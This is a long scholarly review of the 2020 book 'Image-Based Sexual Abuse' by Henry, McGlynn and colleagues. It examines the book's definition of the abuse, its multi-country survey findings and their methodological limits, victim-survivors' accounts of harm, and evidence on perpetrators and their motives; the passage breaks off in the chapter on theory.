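# "Image-Based Sexual Abuse" (2020) by Henry, McGlynn, Flynn, Johnson, Powell and Scott

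## The book and its definition of image-based sexual abuse

*Image-based Sexual Abuse* (2020) is a research monograph about people who take or share nude or sexual images of others without their consent, or threaten to share them. Routledge released it online in June 2020, though the usual citation gives 2021. It has six authors. When it appeared, Nicola Henry and the criminologist Anastasia Powell were at RMIT University in Melbourne, and the criminologist Asher Flynn was at Monash University, also in Melbourne. Clare McGlynn, a professor of law, and Kelly Johnson, a criminologist, were at Durham University in England, and Adrian J. Scott, a forensic psychologist, was at Goldsmiths, University of London.

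The book came out of a project that ran from August 2017 to June 2020 with funding from the Australian Research Council. Monash University's entry for *Image-based Sexual Abuse* lists Henry as the project's lead and Flynn and Powell as chief investigators. McGlynn was a partner investigator, as were the legal scholar Erika Rackley and Nicola Gavey of the University of Auckland. The project's title began with "Revenge Pornography", a label the team argues against in the book's first chapter.

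"Image-Based Sexual Abuse" aims to find out how common the abuse is, what forms it takes and how it affects people, and to examine legal and other responses to it around the world. It draws on a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and on 116 interviews. Chapter 1 explains the terms and previews the findings. Chapters 2 and 3 cover the experiences of victim-survivors, the book's term for people who have gone through the abuse, and the harms they describe. Chapter 4 is about perpetrators, and chapter 5 presents a theory of why they do it. Chapter 6 covers social norms about images and consent, chapter 7 covers what justice means to victim-survivors, and chapter 8 covers prevention. Chapter 9 is the conclusion. Rackley is an additional co-author of chapters 3 and 7, and Gavey of chapter 3.

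### The trouble with "revenge porn"

Image-based sexual abuse was happening before it had a name. In the 1980s *Hustler*, an American pornographic magazine, invited readers to send in photographs of women's genitals, and several women sued it for printing photographs of them without their consent. In a case before the courts in 1986, a man and a woman had stolen another woman's photographs at a party and sent them to the magazine.

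Henry and colleagues searched news and scholarly databases for the phrase "revenge porn" and found it first in a 1993 film review. They found it first applied to a real case in July 2002, when a man put sexual photographs of his former girlfriend on a dumpster because she had left him. In 2005 a New Zealand newspaper used it for websites where people posted images of their former partners. Henry and colleagues also date the term to the mid-2000s, which fits the newspaper article better than their earlier finds. The term became common in 2011, with the attention to IsAnyoneUp.com, a website that published nude images of musicians and sportspeople, and to the later criminal trial of its founder, Hunter Moore. Merriam-Webster added it in April 2016.

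The authors grant that the phrase helped to draw attention to the problem. They report five objections to it.

People often share images for reasons other than revenge, including sexual gratification, money, status among friends, and power over someone. Lawmakers can write the mistaken assumption that revenge is the motive into statutes. Henry, Flynn and Powell pointed out in an earlier report (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2020) that a law requiring proof that the perpetrator meant to cause distress does not cover someone who trades images to impress his peers.

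The phrase is also too narrow, since it brings to mind a former partner who posts pictures. It leaves out threats, secret filming, abuse by strangers and "upskirting" (photographing under someone's clothes).

Revenge is a response to a wrong, so the word also suggests that the victim is to blame for provoking it. One submission to an inquiry by the Parliament of Australia objected that people understand revenge as retribution and therefore as "somewhat justified". Henry and colleagues say only that the phrase "arguably" has this connotation, and they are right to be cautious, because the connotation depends on how people understand the word.

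The word "porn" is also misleading because it likens the images to commercial pornography, although many of them are neither pornographic nor sexually explicit. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in an article with the same main title as the book, add that the word led some legislatures, at first including that of England and Wales, to assume that the law could cover only pornographic images. Some of those affected also dislike the word. Vicky, a victim-survivor whom the team interviewed for its British companion report, *Shattering Lives and Myths* (McGlynn, Rackley and colleagues), asked whether anyone would want pictures of their body "being talked about as porn".

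The fifth objection is that the phrase draws attention to what the picture contains, when it should draw attention to what the perpetrator did. This objection has the broadest implications, because the book's definition also depends partly on what the picture contains.

### Where the replacement came from

McGlynn and Rackley's article in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* turned "image-based sexual abuse" into a legal concept. They credit the phrase to a Sydney newspaper report of October 2015 and first used it themselves the following month, in evidence to the Scottish Parliament. Around that time, Henry, Powell and Flynn were writing of "image-based sexual exploitation", and a support service told the Australian inquiry that it preferred this term to "revenge porn". McGlynn and Rackley chose "abuse" because they thought it conveyed the harm better and matched what victim-survivors said.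 By 2020 the two groups were writing together and using McGlynn and Rackley's term.

McGlynn and Rackley call the conduct sexual abuse, which places it on the sociologist Liz Kelly's "continuum of sexual violence", the idea that forms of sexual violence shade into one another and share a common character. They want legislators to treat it as a sexual offence and support services to treat it as part of violence against women. Using other labels from the literature, such as "non-consensual pornography" and "non-consensual sexting", does not commit a writer to placing the conduct on the continuum. A reader who doubts that every instance belongs there therefore has a reason to resist the name "image-based sexual abuse".

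### What the definition covers

The book defines image-based sexual abuse as any of three acts: "the non-consensual taking of nude or sexual images", sharing such images without consent, or threatening to share them. It then defines three words.

- **Taking** means photographing or recording a still or moving image. It also includes altering an image, digitally or otherwise, so that the person in it appears to pose in a nude or sexual way or to perform a sexual act.
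- **Sharing** means giving others access to an image. Showing it to one other person counts, as does sending it by phone or uploading it to a website.
- **Images** are photographs and videos. Text and written forms of speech fall outside the definition.

The authors exclude pornography that consenting adults make or circulate among themselves, while acknowledging a feminist debate about what consent means there.

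This definition differs from McGlynn and Rackley's 2017 version, which covered the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images". The book lists threats as a separate behaviour, adds the word "nude" and drops the word "private". McGlynn and Rackley used "private" to distinguish people who chose to expose themselves from people who did not. An upskirt photograph taken on a bus is private in their sense, although the bus is a public place. A photograph of a streaker at a match is not, because the streaker gave up control over who would look. Taken literally, the book's definition would cover a spectator's photograph of the streaker. This is probably unintended, and a statute based on the definition would need to restore a similar limit.

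### Three hard cases

A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video made with AI, here one that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act. No camera recorded the victim this way, so in ordinary speech nobody "took" the image. The book counts altering an image as taking it, so the maker has committed the abuse even before anyone else sees the result. This definition fits a face moved onto another body better than it fits an image generated from scratch, though the book's examples include using AI to "construct" fake videos, and the companion report refers to "taking or creating" images.

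Three of the 52 lawyers, police, advocates and other specialists in the Australian report thought that fakes cause less harm and so should not count as image-based sexual abuse. Sarah's experience, described in the companion report, is a strong argument against this view. Someone edited her Facebook photographs into hardcore pornography and posted it under her real name with her profile picture. Viewers had every reason to believe the woman was Sarah, even though the images were fake.

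A second difficulty is how to treat threats to share an image that may not exist. The book's definition includes threats to share images without specifying that the images must be real. In their earlier report for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Henry, Flynn and Powell stated explicitly that in "sextortion", where the perpetrator uses a threat to extract money, sexual acts or more images, the threat counts whether or not the image exists. This reading is sensible because the threat works through the victim's belief, and a victim who has been filmed secretly, or fears it, cannot check. In the companion report, McGlynn and colleagues also include threats to take or create an image. The book's three behaviours do not cover someone who threatens only to make a fake, but the gap is small because a person who makes that threat will usually threaten to show the fake to others too.

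In the third and most ordinary case, a woman sends her boyfriend a nude photograph, and he later shows it to a friend on his phone. She consented to the picture and to his having it, but under the book's definition he has still shared it without consent, because showing an image to even one person counts as sharing it. McGlynn and Rackley explain why: "Consent to one course of action is not consent to another." On their account, a picture can be shared with three or four people with permission and still be private with respect to everyone else.

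Data also support including showing in the definition, since it was more common than sending in a 2015 study by Crofts and colleagues. In that study, which the Australian report cites, 20% of young people had shown someone an image without the consent of the person in it, while 6% had sent one on.

The drawback is that one term now covers both the boyfriend with his phone and a blackmailer. McGlynn and Rackley accept this, and say that not everything within the concept need be a crime. Henry, McGlynn and colleagues return to the problem in the book's sixth chapter. They write in the abstract of *The Missing Culture of Consent* that people do not always perceive such behaviour as overtly harmful.

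### Photographs without nudity

The definition works least well for photographs that show nothing nude or sexual but still seriously harm the person in them. The fullest evidence comes from Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026). Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of gender-based violence, interviewed 64 people from Pakistan and its diaspora between July 2025 and February 2026: 32 survivors, 18 other community members and 14 experts. They described harm from pictures of a woman beside a male classmate, dancing at a party, or without her usual headscarf. The consequences included forced marriage, the loss of work or schooling, violence from relatives and fear of being killed. The interviews cannot show how common such cases are, but they do show that some are as serious as any involving nudity. Amna Batool of the University of Michigan, who interviewed victims,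 their relatives and investigating officers in Pakistan, also found in *Expanding Concepts of Non-Consensual Image-Disclosure Abuse* that the range of harmful images there is much broader than in Western accounts.

Chayn therefore defines image-based abuse as taking, sharing or threatening to share an image of someone without their consent, whatever the image shows. *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws* (Blum-Dumontet, 2026), by Chayn's head of policy, makes the same argument and points out that the problem also occurs outside conservative communities. In Britain, a stalker posted Charlotte Hooper's ordinary selfies on pornographic websites, where men were encouraged to comment on them.

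The book's definition covers any case in which someone alters an innocent photograph into a sexual one. It might also cover Hooper's selfies, because the book does not define "sexual", and McGlynn and Rackley had favoured a broad and flexible reading that takes account of the purpose of the law and the harm. It does not cover the case of the woman beside her classmate. McGlynn and Rackley accepted this limit in 2017. They acknowledged in a footnote that misuse of non-sexual images can cause harm, but said that their subject was sexual violence.

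That answer is coherent but seems inconsistent with the fifth objection to "revenge porn". If the focus should be on the perpetrator's act and not the picture's content, it is hard to see why the content should decide whether there was abuse.

A definition based only on consent has the opposite fault of being too broad. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, uses "image-based abuse" this broadly, and its examples include sharing a picture of a child from outside one's own family. Blum-Dumontet responds to the worry about free expression by citing French law, which generally requires consent to publish a picture of an identifiable person but makes exceptions for news, officials at work and images of historical value. She concedes that France does not publish exact figures on convictions under these provisions, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

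Some lawmakers have compromised by widening the list of protected images. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), enforces a statute under which an intimate image can be one that shows a person without religious or cultural attire that they normally wear in public. Most of the specialists in the earlier Australian report had opposed putting such cultural standards into legislation at that time. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for a similar change in March 2025, according to SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025), but Chayn reported in June 2026 that British law still covered only nude or sexually explicit images. A rule about dress would protect the woman without her headscarf, but not the dancer or the woman beside her classmate.

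The Social Science Research Council uses a more promising arrangement, which treats image-based sexual abuse as one kind of image-based abuse. This keeps the link to sexual violence that the book emphasizes and gives the other cases a name. It also makes clear that a study using the book's definition will not count those cases.

### The terms in use in 2025 and 2026

There is no single agreed term for this abuse. British parliamentarians use "non-consensual intimate image (NCII) abuse", as in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), a letter to a justice minister. Campaigners commenting on the same government response used the book's term in the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown* (2025). The Australian regulator runs an "image-based abuse" scheme, and Chayn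 also uses that term.

Researchers who use the same term can disagree about its scope. Hall, Hearn and Lewis's *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* includes images that are merely "sexually suggestive", but its summary definition mentions only sharing. British and Australian lawmakers favour the word "intimate", which has critics on both sides of the dispute over nudity. McGlynn and Rackley avoided it in 2017 because it might cover more than sexual material, and Chayn avoids it because its meaning varies between cultures, communities and people.

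## Who is affected and what harm they describe

How many people count as victim-survivors depends on how researchers turn the definition into questions. In mid-2019, the team surveyed 2,054 people in Australia, 2,028 in the United Kingdom and 2,027 in New Zealand, all aged 16 to 64. For each of the book's three behaviours, the survey listed ten kinds of image, including pictures in which the person was only partly clothed. Respondents marked whether anyone had taken, shared or threatened to share such an image of them without their consent since they were 16. The results counted anyone who answered yes to at least one of the thirty items as a victim-survivor.

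### An online panel and its limits

The figures below come mainly from *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, a companion paper on the same survey by Powell, Scott and colleagues. The company Qualtrics recruited the respondents from its online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, and set quotas to match the census mix of ages and genders. It reportedly sent 64,241 invitations, a response rate of about 9.5%. The authors state that the sample was not representative.

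A conventional margin of error depends on knowing each person's chance of selection, which nobody knows for an opt-in panel. Quotas can supply the right number of 30-year-old women but can't ensure that they are typical of women that age. Panel members spend time online, where much of this abuse happens, and people who have experienced it may be more willing to answer questions about it, though those it hurt badly may decline. Careless answers raise the reported rate, because one mistaken yes is enough to count someone as a victim. The rate also misses people who don't know that images of them exist, which lowers it.

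Powell and colleagues cite earlier research in which panels with quotas gave results close to those of population-based samples. This is somewhat reassuring, but the quotas covered only age and gender. In their sample, 22.2% of people needed help with daily movement or communication, while census figures for disability in the three countries range from 14% to 18%. Powell and colleagues consider this a good match, but the excess matters because this group reported far more abuse than other respondents.

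| Experience since age 16 | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image taken | 33.2% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| Image shared | 20.9% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
| Threat to share | 18.7% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Any of the three | 37.7% | 38.1% | 37.4% |
| All three | 14.1% | 11.4% | 17.1% |

The headline figure of 37.7% is good evidence that image-based sexual abuse is common, but a poor estimate of the exact share of people who have experienced it. A later survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries by Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) used a similar definition and found 22.6%. The two surveys covered different countries, so the difference could be due to location as well as method.

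### Did the abuse increase after 2016?

The team's earlier survey, in 2016, covered 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49. Henry, Flynn and Powell's paper on it for the Australian Institute of Criminology, also called *Image-based Sexual Abuse*, reports that 22.7% had experienced at least one of the three behaviours. In 2019 the Australian figure was 35.2%. A press release from RMIT University, *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse* (2020), described this as a rise from 1 in 5 people to 1 in 3. The team's summary report on the 2019 survey, which shares the book's main title, adds that sharing had almost doubled, from 10.6% to 19.4%, as had threats, from 8.6% to 17.2%.

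The questions differed between 2016 and 2019. The team listed nine kinds of image for each behaviour in 2016 and ten in 2019. The addition was probably digitally altered images. In 2016, a question about discovering a "photoshopped" sexual picture of oneself was in a separate list of eleven items about sexual selfies and similar behaviour, and by 2019 that list had only ten items. The team also changed panel companies, and the 2016 response rate was only 3.8%.

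The sample also changed in two other ways. Older people report less abuse, so including people aged 50 to 64 in the 2019 survey should have lowered the figure. But the share of respondents who needed daily assistance was about 12% in 2016 and 22% across the three countries in 2019, which should have raised it. Reweighting the 2019 results to the 2016 share lowers the overall figure from 37.7% to about 35%, so this second change explains only a small part of the difference.

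A stronger reason for doubt is that both surveys measured experience since the age of 16. Such a figure normally changes slowly because it accumulates over decades. For it to rise from 22.7% to 35.2% in three years, roughly one in six of the people who had never experienced the abuse would have had to experience it in that time. Some increase is plausible, but these two surveys cannot establish its size.

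Between these two surveys, the eSafety Commissioner ran another in Australia, the *Image-Based Abuse National Survey* (2017). It used a sounder method, drawing some of its 4,122 respondents from a panel recruited by probability sampling. It covered only images posted online or sent on, and found that 11% of adults had experienced this. That total agrees with the 2016 survey's figure for sharing, but the 2017 survey found that 15% of women and 7% of men were affected, compared with 9.2% of women and 12.5% of men in 2016. The agreement on the total may therefore be partly luck.

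### Sexuality, disability and age

In the 2019 survey, 56.4% of lesbian, gay, bisexual and other sexuality-diverse (LGB+) respondents reported some form of the abuse, compared with 35.4% of heterosexual respondents. Among people who needed daily assistance, 59.3% reported it, compared with 31.6% of others. Powell and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic was associated with the abuse when the others were held constant. The odds of reporting abuse were 1.61 times as high for LGB+ respondents as for heterosexual respondents, and 2.63 times as high for people needing assistance as for others. Being younger was also associated with slightly higher odds.

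*Image-Based Sexual Abuse* describes the outcome of its regression as any victimisation, but its statistics suggest a narrower outcome. It reports that the model correctly classified 98.1% of people without the outcome, 56.1% of those with it, and 92.1% overall. If 37.7% of respondents had the outcome, the overall figure would be about 82%. It reaches 92% only if about 14% had it, and 14.1% of respondents had experienced all three behaviours. The odds ratios may therefore describe this more heavily victimised group. The simple percentages, which do not depend on the model, point in the same direction as the odds ratios.

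The odds of abuse were about five times as high for people who had sent, made or requested sexual images, or done something similar, as for other respondents. Part of the reason is surely that existing images can be misused. But in 2016, 10% of people who had never sent a sexual selfie still reported abuse, often because someone had photographed or filmed them without permission.

The 2019 model did not retain race and ethnicity as predictors. In the 2016 survey, 50% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents reported abuse, compared with 22% of other Australians, but only about 100 Indigenous people took part. The 2019 analysis cannot show whether this difference holds because it grouped Indigenous respondents with Black, Asian and other minority ethnic respondents. It also left out the 53 transgender and non-binary respondents, who were too few to compare.

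### Altered images

In *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022) examined altered images in the same three-country project. They found that this abuse involves "poly-victimization" and "poly-perpetration", meaning it tends to occur among people who experience, or commit, several kinds of abuse. This suggests that altering images is more another method of abuse than a separate problem.

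Other data from the period suggest that altered images were then a small part of image-based sexual abuse. In the eSafety Commissioner's 2017 survey, 5% of people whose images had been shared said that the most recent one had been altered to show them in a sexual way. Another 35% did not know what kind of picture it was, so the true share could be higher. All this research predates the AI image generators of the 2020s, so it cannot show how common deepfakes are now. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) treats deepfakes as an expanded but distinct form of image-based sexual abuse.

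### Does the abuse belong on a continuum of sexual violence?

Kelly argues that much sexual violence is alike in that men largely use it to control women. Feminist scholars who apply her continuum to images add that image-based sexual abuse causes similar harm to other sexual violence and often accompanies it. They conclude that it is a form of gendered violence.

The survey moderately supports the claim about overlap. When the team asked victim-survivors about their most significant experience, 59.4% said the same person had also abused them in another way, with almost identical figures for women and men. However, the two most common answers were further image-based abuse and unwanted messages, while 8.3% reported physical harm. The list of possible answers did not include sexual assault, so the survey did not directly test the link with the rest of the continuum.

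The overall figures give less support to the premise about men controlling women. Women and men were about equally likely to report any abuse, and gender did not predict it. Men more often reported that someone had shared their images (24.1% of men and 18.0% of women). The overall rates were also close in 2016, although the team asked men about only six of its nine kinds of image. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that such results raise the question of whether the idea of gendered violence fits this abuse.

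The details of the abuse further support the premise. Among those who answered the follow-up questions, 22.1% of women and 15.0% of men said that the same perpetrator had tried to limit or control them. Fear for their safety was also more common among women (11.7% against 4.8%), as was physical harm (10.1% against 6.1%). Women were more likely to name a former partner as the perpetrator, and men a friend. Similarly, *Not Just ‘Revenge Pornography’* (Henry, Powell and Flynn, 2017) reports that half of the women in the 2016 survey who had received threats were very or extremely afraid for their safety, against 42% of the men. Umbach and colleagues also found similar rates of abuse among women and men but greater harm to women.

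Only about 957 of the 2,306 victim-survivors in the 2019 survey answered the follow-up questions. If their experiences differed from those of the people who stopped, the survey could overstate or understate the differences between women and men. Those differences were also small as measured by phi, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Phi was 0.09 for control, 0.12 for fear and only 0.08 for men's higher rate of shared images, so if the first two differences are too small to matter, the third is as well. Phi also tends to be low for rare experiences. Women were more than twice as likely as men to report fear, though this rests on 60 women and 21 men.

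The largest difference between women and men was in the gender of the perpetrator. Among women, 76.8% said that a man was responsible, while among men, 50.3% named a woman and 42.9% a man. Powell and colleagues write in their discussion that men were most likely to be victimised by other men, but their figures contradict this. Men commit more of the abuse overall, but a theory in which men use it to control women leaves out many of the men in this survey.

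Defenders of the continuum reply first that surveys miss victims who don't know about their abuse. Research on closed websites where people trade such pictures suggests that most of the pictures show women and girls, many of whom may never find out. If so, surveys would undercount women. This is a good reason not to treat the equal rates as final, but it doesn't establish the true rates.

The other reply changes the theory. Boyle, a scholar of gender and violence, argues for several continua that cross one another, with image-based abuse most gendered where abuse through technology meets sexual violence and abuse by partners. Boyle also holds that violence can be gendered because it expresses ideas about how men and women should behave, whatever the number of victims of each sex. Powell and colleagues adopt this version, which fits the data better but is more limited. It supports placing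 an abusive partner's threats on the continuum of sexual violence, without showing that every act under the book's definition belongs there. Deciding that requires evidence about why people commit these acts, because counts of victims can no longer settle it.

### What 75 victim-survivors described

The premise about similar harm depends mostly on interviews. *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (2020), by McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, analyses interviews with 75 victim-survivors, 25 from each country. The interviews took place between November 2017 and July 2018, before the 2019 survey, so they are not follow-ups with its respondents. The team recruited through paid Facebook advertisements, private Facebook groups, Twitter, notices, word of mouth and, in a few cases, support organisations. Participants had to be adults who had experienced at least one of the three behaviours, and they received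 a shopping voucher.

The victim-survivors interviewed were very different from the survey sample. Sixty-seven were women and six were men, 68% were under 30, and 81% were white. Most had had images shared without their consent. Just under a third had experienced the abuse alongside domestic abuse.

McGlynn and colleagues argue that describing harm as a list of symptoms misses the damage to someone's work, friendships and freedom, and makes the problem look like a disorder in the individual. They accept that diagnoses such as post-traumatic stress disorder fit some people and help to justify funding for support. To describe the harm more fully, they took a phenomenological approach, which starts from how people experience their lives as a whole, and identified five connected harms.

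**Social rupture** is harm that divides a person's life into before and after the abuse. It affects how people see themselves, their bodies and everyone around them. Anna changed her hair colour and put on weight so that nobody would recognise her. *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* calls this harm social because other people's reactions are part of it. Strangers sent Amara racist and misogynistic abuse, and Tia's experience put her at greater risk of so-called honour-based violence.

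**Constancy** means that the abuse does not end, because the pictures stay available and every new viewing repeats the violation. Maya said there would never be a day when all the images of her could be deleted. This harm depends on the image more than the other harms do, and it is the clearest difference between this abuse and an unrecorded assault.

**Existential threat** is the fear of what may come next, even if nobody ever shares the picture. Whenever Heather received a message, she wondered whether it was someone telling her that the picture had been shared. Louise, whose perpetrator had threatened to send images, took an overdose. McGlynn and colleagues admit that this harm is hard to separate from constancy in practice. Stephen, one of the men, described both. He checked his phone so compulsively that his work suffered.

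**Isolation** follows from shame, lost trust and being blamed by others. Faith cut herself off from friends and family and stayed in her room. Others closed their social media accounts or used them far less, and so lost contact with people who had done nothing wrong.

**Constrained liberty** covers what people stop doing because they no longer feel safe. Clara began dressing herself and her daughters in extra layers in public. *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* takes the idea partly from Evan Stark, a scholar of domestic abuse, who argued that harm includes what victims are prevented from doing. In its account, this is the most gendered of the five harms because the women connected it with a wider fear of men. With only six men in the group, the interviews cannot show how far men share it.

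These accounts are strong evidence of the harms and how they arise. They show, for instance, why an unfulfilled threat can be devastating, which supports the book's decision to count threats as abuse. In the 2016 survey, Henry and colleagues also found distress consistent with moderate to severe depression or anxiety in 80% of people who had received threats, 75% of those whose images had been shared and 67% of those whose images had been taken. The survey did not measure distress before the abuse, so it cannot show how much of it the abuse caused.

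The interviews cannot show how often any of the five harms occurs, because people who answer an advertisement for victim-survivors have usually already decided that something serious happened to them. "Image-Based Sexual Abuse" suggests this as a reason why so many more women than men came forward. It also weakens the finding that the degree of harm did not depend on the form of the abuse or on the relationship with the perpetrator. Someone who shrugged off a friend showing their picture to others would have had little reason to volunteer, so the interviews probably missed the milder cases that might have revealed a difference.

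About one in six of those who answered the 2019 survey's follow-up questions reported no emotional concerns about their most significant experience. McGlynn and colleagues distinguish the wrong from the harm. They argue that taking or sharing a nude or sexual image without consent violates a person's dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy whether or not the person suffers, and that the criminal law should not require victim-survivors to prove that they suffered.

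## Who commits the abuse and how the authors explain it

In the 2019 survey, 1,070 of the 6,109 respondents (17.5%) said they had taken, shared or threatened to share a nude or sexual image of someone without consent. *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*, a 2022 companion paper by Powell, Scott and colleagues, breaks these answers down. Its discussion section puts the total at one in three, but this must be a mistake, because its results give about one in six.

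| Admitted behaviour | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took an image | 15.8% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| Shared an image | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Threatened to share | 8.8% | 5.8% | 12.0% |
| Any of the three | 17.5% | 13.1% | 22.3% |
| All three | 7.8% | 5.1% | 10.8% |

In their most recent incident, 45.3% of respondents who had taken an image took it of a current partner and 17.8% of a former one. Among those who had shared an image, 30.4% shared one of a current partner and 21.6% one of a former partner. Among those who had made threats, 27.0% threatened a current partner and 24.2% a former one. Former partners, whom the phrase "revenge porn" brings to mind, made up less than a quarter of the victims of each behaviour.

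### Men, women and sexual minorities

Of the 2,928 men, 653 admitted some form of the abuse and 2,275 did not, so their odds of admitting it were 0.287. Of the 3,181 women, 417 admitted it and 2,764 did not, so their odds were 0.151. The men's odds were therefore 1.90 times the women's. When Powell and colleagues held other characteristics constant, including online dating, experience of being a victim and attitudes towards the abuse, this odds ratio fell to 1.59, with a confidence interval of 1.34 to 1.88.

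The lower figure may understate the difference between men and women. Men are more likely to hold attitudes that excuse the abuse, and if those attitudes are part of why men commit more of it, holding them constant removes part of that difference.

According to the abstract of *Image-based Sexual Abuse*, perpetration is also higher among younger men and men from sexual minorities. In the companion paper, 28.6% of LGB+ respondents admitted some abuse, compared with 16.1% of heterosexual respondents, but the paper does not separate gay and bisexual men from lesbian and bisexual women. Once the team controlled for other factors, neither sexuality nor age predicted perpetration. The book's statement can still be true as a description of the rates, but it gives no reason to think that a gay man is more likely to offend than a heterosexual man who dates online and exchanges sexual pictures as often.

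The test behind this result seems to have the same problem as the team's regression on victims. The only model in the paper that includes sexuality gives it an odds ratio of 1.19, which is not statistically significant. But the model's classification rates imply that about 7.6% of respondents had the outcome, which is close to the 7.8% who had done all three things and far from 17.5%. The result for sexuality therefore probably describes only the respondents who had done all three.

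Perpetrators were often victims too. Of the 1,070 people who admitted abuse, 677 (63%) said someone had shared images of them, compared with 12% of other respondents. Powell and colleagues suggest that some perpetrators may have been retaliating, but add that the survey cannot show whether they were victims or perpetrators first. Careless answering could produce the same pattern, since a person who ticks "yes" to every question counts as both a victim and a perpetrator.

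### Attitudes that excuse the abuse

The survey included an 18-item scale that the team modelled on measures of belief in rape myths. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Twelve statements minimise the harm or excuse the perpetrator, and the other six blame the victim (Flynn, Cama and colleagues, *Victim-Blaming and Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, 2023). An example of the first type is that women should be flattered if a partner shows nude images of them to close friends. An example of the second is that people who send a nude image are partly responsible if it ends up online.

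Few respondents minimised the harm. The average score on that part was 2.50, and 6.4% of respondents averaged 5 or more. Blame was much more common, with an average score of 3.79 and 32.1% of respondents averaging 5 or more.

Minimising attitudes were less common than blaming ones but had the stronger link with perpetration. Each additional point on the minimising part of the scale went with 36% higher odds of having committed the abuse, so a person who scored 4 had about 1.85 times the odds of an otherwise similar person who scored 2. Blame did not remain in the final model. Many people who would never share such a picture still seem to think the person in it was foolish.

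Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that the excuses may come before or after the abuse, and a single survey cannot show which came first. Victims, too, scored higher on both parts of the scale. Flynn and colleagues suggest that some victims have absorbed the blame that others direct at them. Another possible explanation is that some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, since agreeing with any of the 18 statements raises the score.

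The book's sixth chapter argues that a culture of consent is missing, and the blame scores suggest that people recognise the harm of the abuse more readily than the need for permission. Most respondents accepted that the abuse is harmful, yet about a third leaned towards blaming the person who had made or sent the picture. Some institutions do the same. A policy worker in Scotland told the researchers about a school that made pupils whose images had been shared stand up in assembly as a warning to the others. This taught the other pupils to avoid taking pictures, but it didn't teach them to ask before passing one on.

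### Is power and control the main motive?

In the book's fourth chapter, *Image-based sexual abuse perpetration*, Henry, McGlynn and colleagues argue that power and control were "overarching themes" across perpetrators' different motives. The book's abstract calls power and control the dominant theme.

Much of the evidence for this comes from victim-survivors. For *Shattering Lives and Myths*, McGlynn and colleagues asked 25 victim-survivors in Britain why they thought the perpetrator had abused them. Over half named control as a primary motive, and the overwhelming majority of these had experienced the abuse in an intimate relationship. Liz's boyfriend used to joke that he could show people her photographs if they ever fell out. Katherine had avoided having any such pictures so that her partner could never threaten her with them, but then found that he had secretly photographed her throughout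 their relationship.

Other interviewees in the same report gave different explanations. Vicky thought her boyfriend wanted to show her off to his friends. She linked this to a "laddish lifestyle" in which men compare how many women they have slept with. McGlynn and colleagues say that men like this care more about how others see them than about harming the woman.

Victim-survivors can describe a pattern of behaviour that no single incident would reveal, but they have to infer the perpetrator's motives. Perpetrators know more about their own motives but have good reason to describe them as harmless. *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse* reports that perpetrators in the 2019 survey gave reasons including fun, flirting, impressing friends, controlling the person and getting back at them. There is reason to treat "fun" with suspicion, because the 16 perpetrators interviewed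 in eSafety's *Image-based abuse perp motivations* showed little remorse, played down what they had done and tended to blame the victim.

Parton and Rogers (2025) reviewed 60 publications from Britain and Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In one study, by Walker and colleagues, people mostly explained their behaviour as fun or a joke, though some wanted revenge or meant to cause distress. In another, by Clancy and colleagues, the most common reasons were that the person in the picture was attractive and that sharing it was a joke. Parton and Rogers also found evidence that control was a motive, especially between partners. They write that perpetrators' own accounts confirm this, but they cite work by Henry and others, which may not be independent of the book.

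*Identifying drivers of nonconsensual intimate image sharing*, a synthesis of research on perpetrators, emphasizes showing off as a motive. Its main conclusion is that sharing these images is chiefly a form of bonding among boys and men. Male perpetrators were more likely to report motives related to showing off, while female perpetrators were more likely to report teasing, malice or revenge.

The book draws on Henry and Flynn's 2019 study of websites where people trade such images. That study also found that sexual gratification and status mattered more than revenge. Members had their own slang, set one another challenges and sometimes posted a woman's name with links to her social media accounts. On one forum, the challenge was to photograph a wife or girlfriend nude in a public place and upload the picture without her knowledge.

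Control is therefore a convincing explanation of much of the abuse between partners, but the evidence does not show that it is the main motive for image-based sexual abuse as a whole. The authors could reply that a man who passes a picture around for a laugh still exercises power over the woman in it. That is true, but it describes the effect of his act on her, not his motive.

### How the book explains the abuse

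In the fifth chapter of *Image-based Sexual Abuse*, "Visual criminality", the authors reject single-cause explanations. Psychological theories focus on factors such as childhood abuse, low self-esteem and alcohol, and often overlook the culture in which people learn what is acceptable. Evolutionary theories treat sexual aggression as inherited and leave little room for power. Feminist sociological theories start from men's dominance in society but tend to leave out how individuals think, which makes it hard to explain why only some men offend. The authors want a "feminist ecological" account, in which individuals belong to peer groups within a society that ranks men above women, and each level influences the others.

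Henry and her co-authors begin with **routine activities theory**, which holds that crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. On image-trading sites, the targets are already present in pictures that a partner often took or received. The people best placed to protect a woman, such as her partner or friends, may be the ones posting the pictures. The authors use the theory to argue that technology companies should act as guardians. They do not accept it as a full explanation because it takes the offender's motivation for granted and can lead to advice that women should take fewer pictures.

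**Strain theory** partly explains that motivation. People who cannot reach the goals their society values may form subcultures where they can gain recognition in other ways. Strain theorists traditionally focused on poor young men and money, and paid little attention to gender. The authors therefore add Nietzsche's idea of *ressentiment*, a bitterness that leads people to look for someone to blame, and apply it to men who feel that women have denied them the status they deserve.

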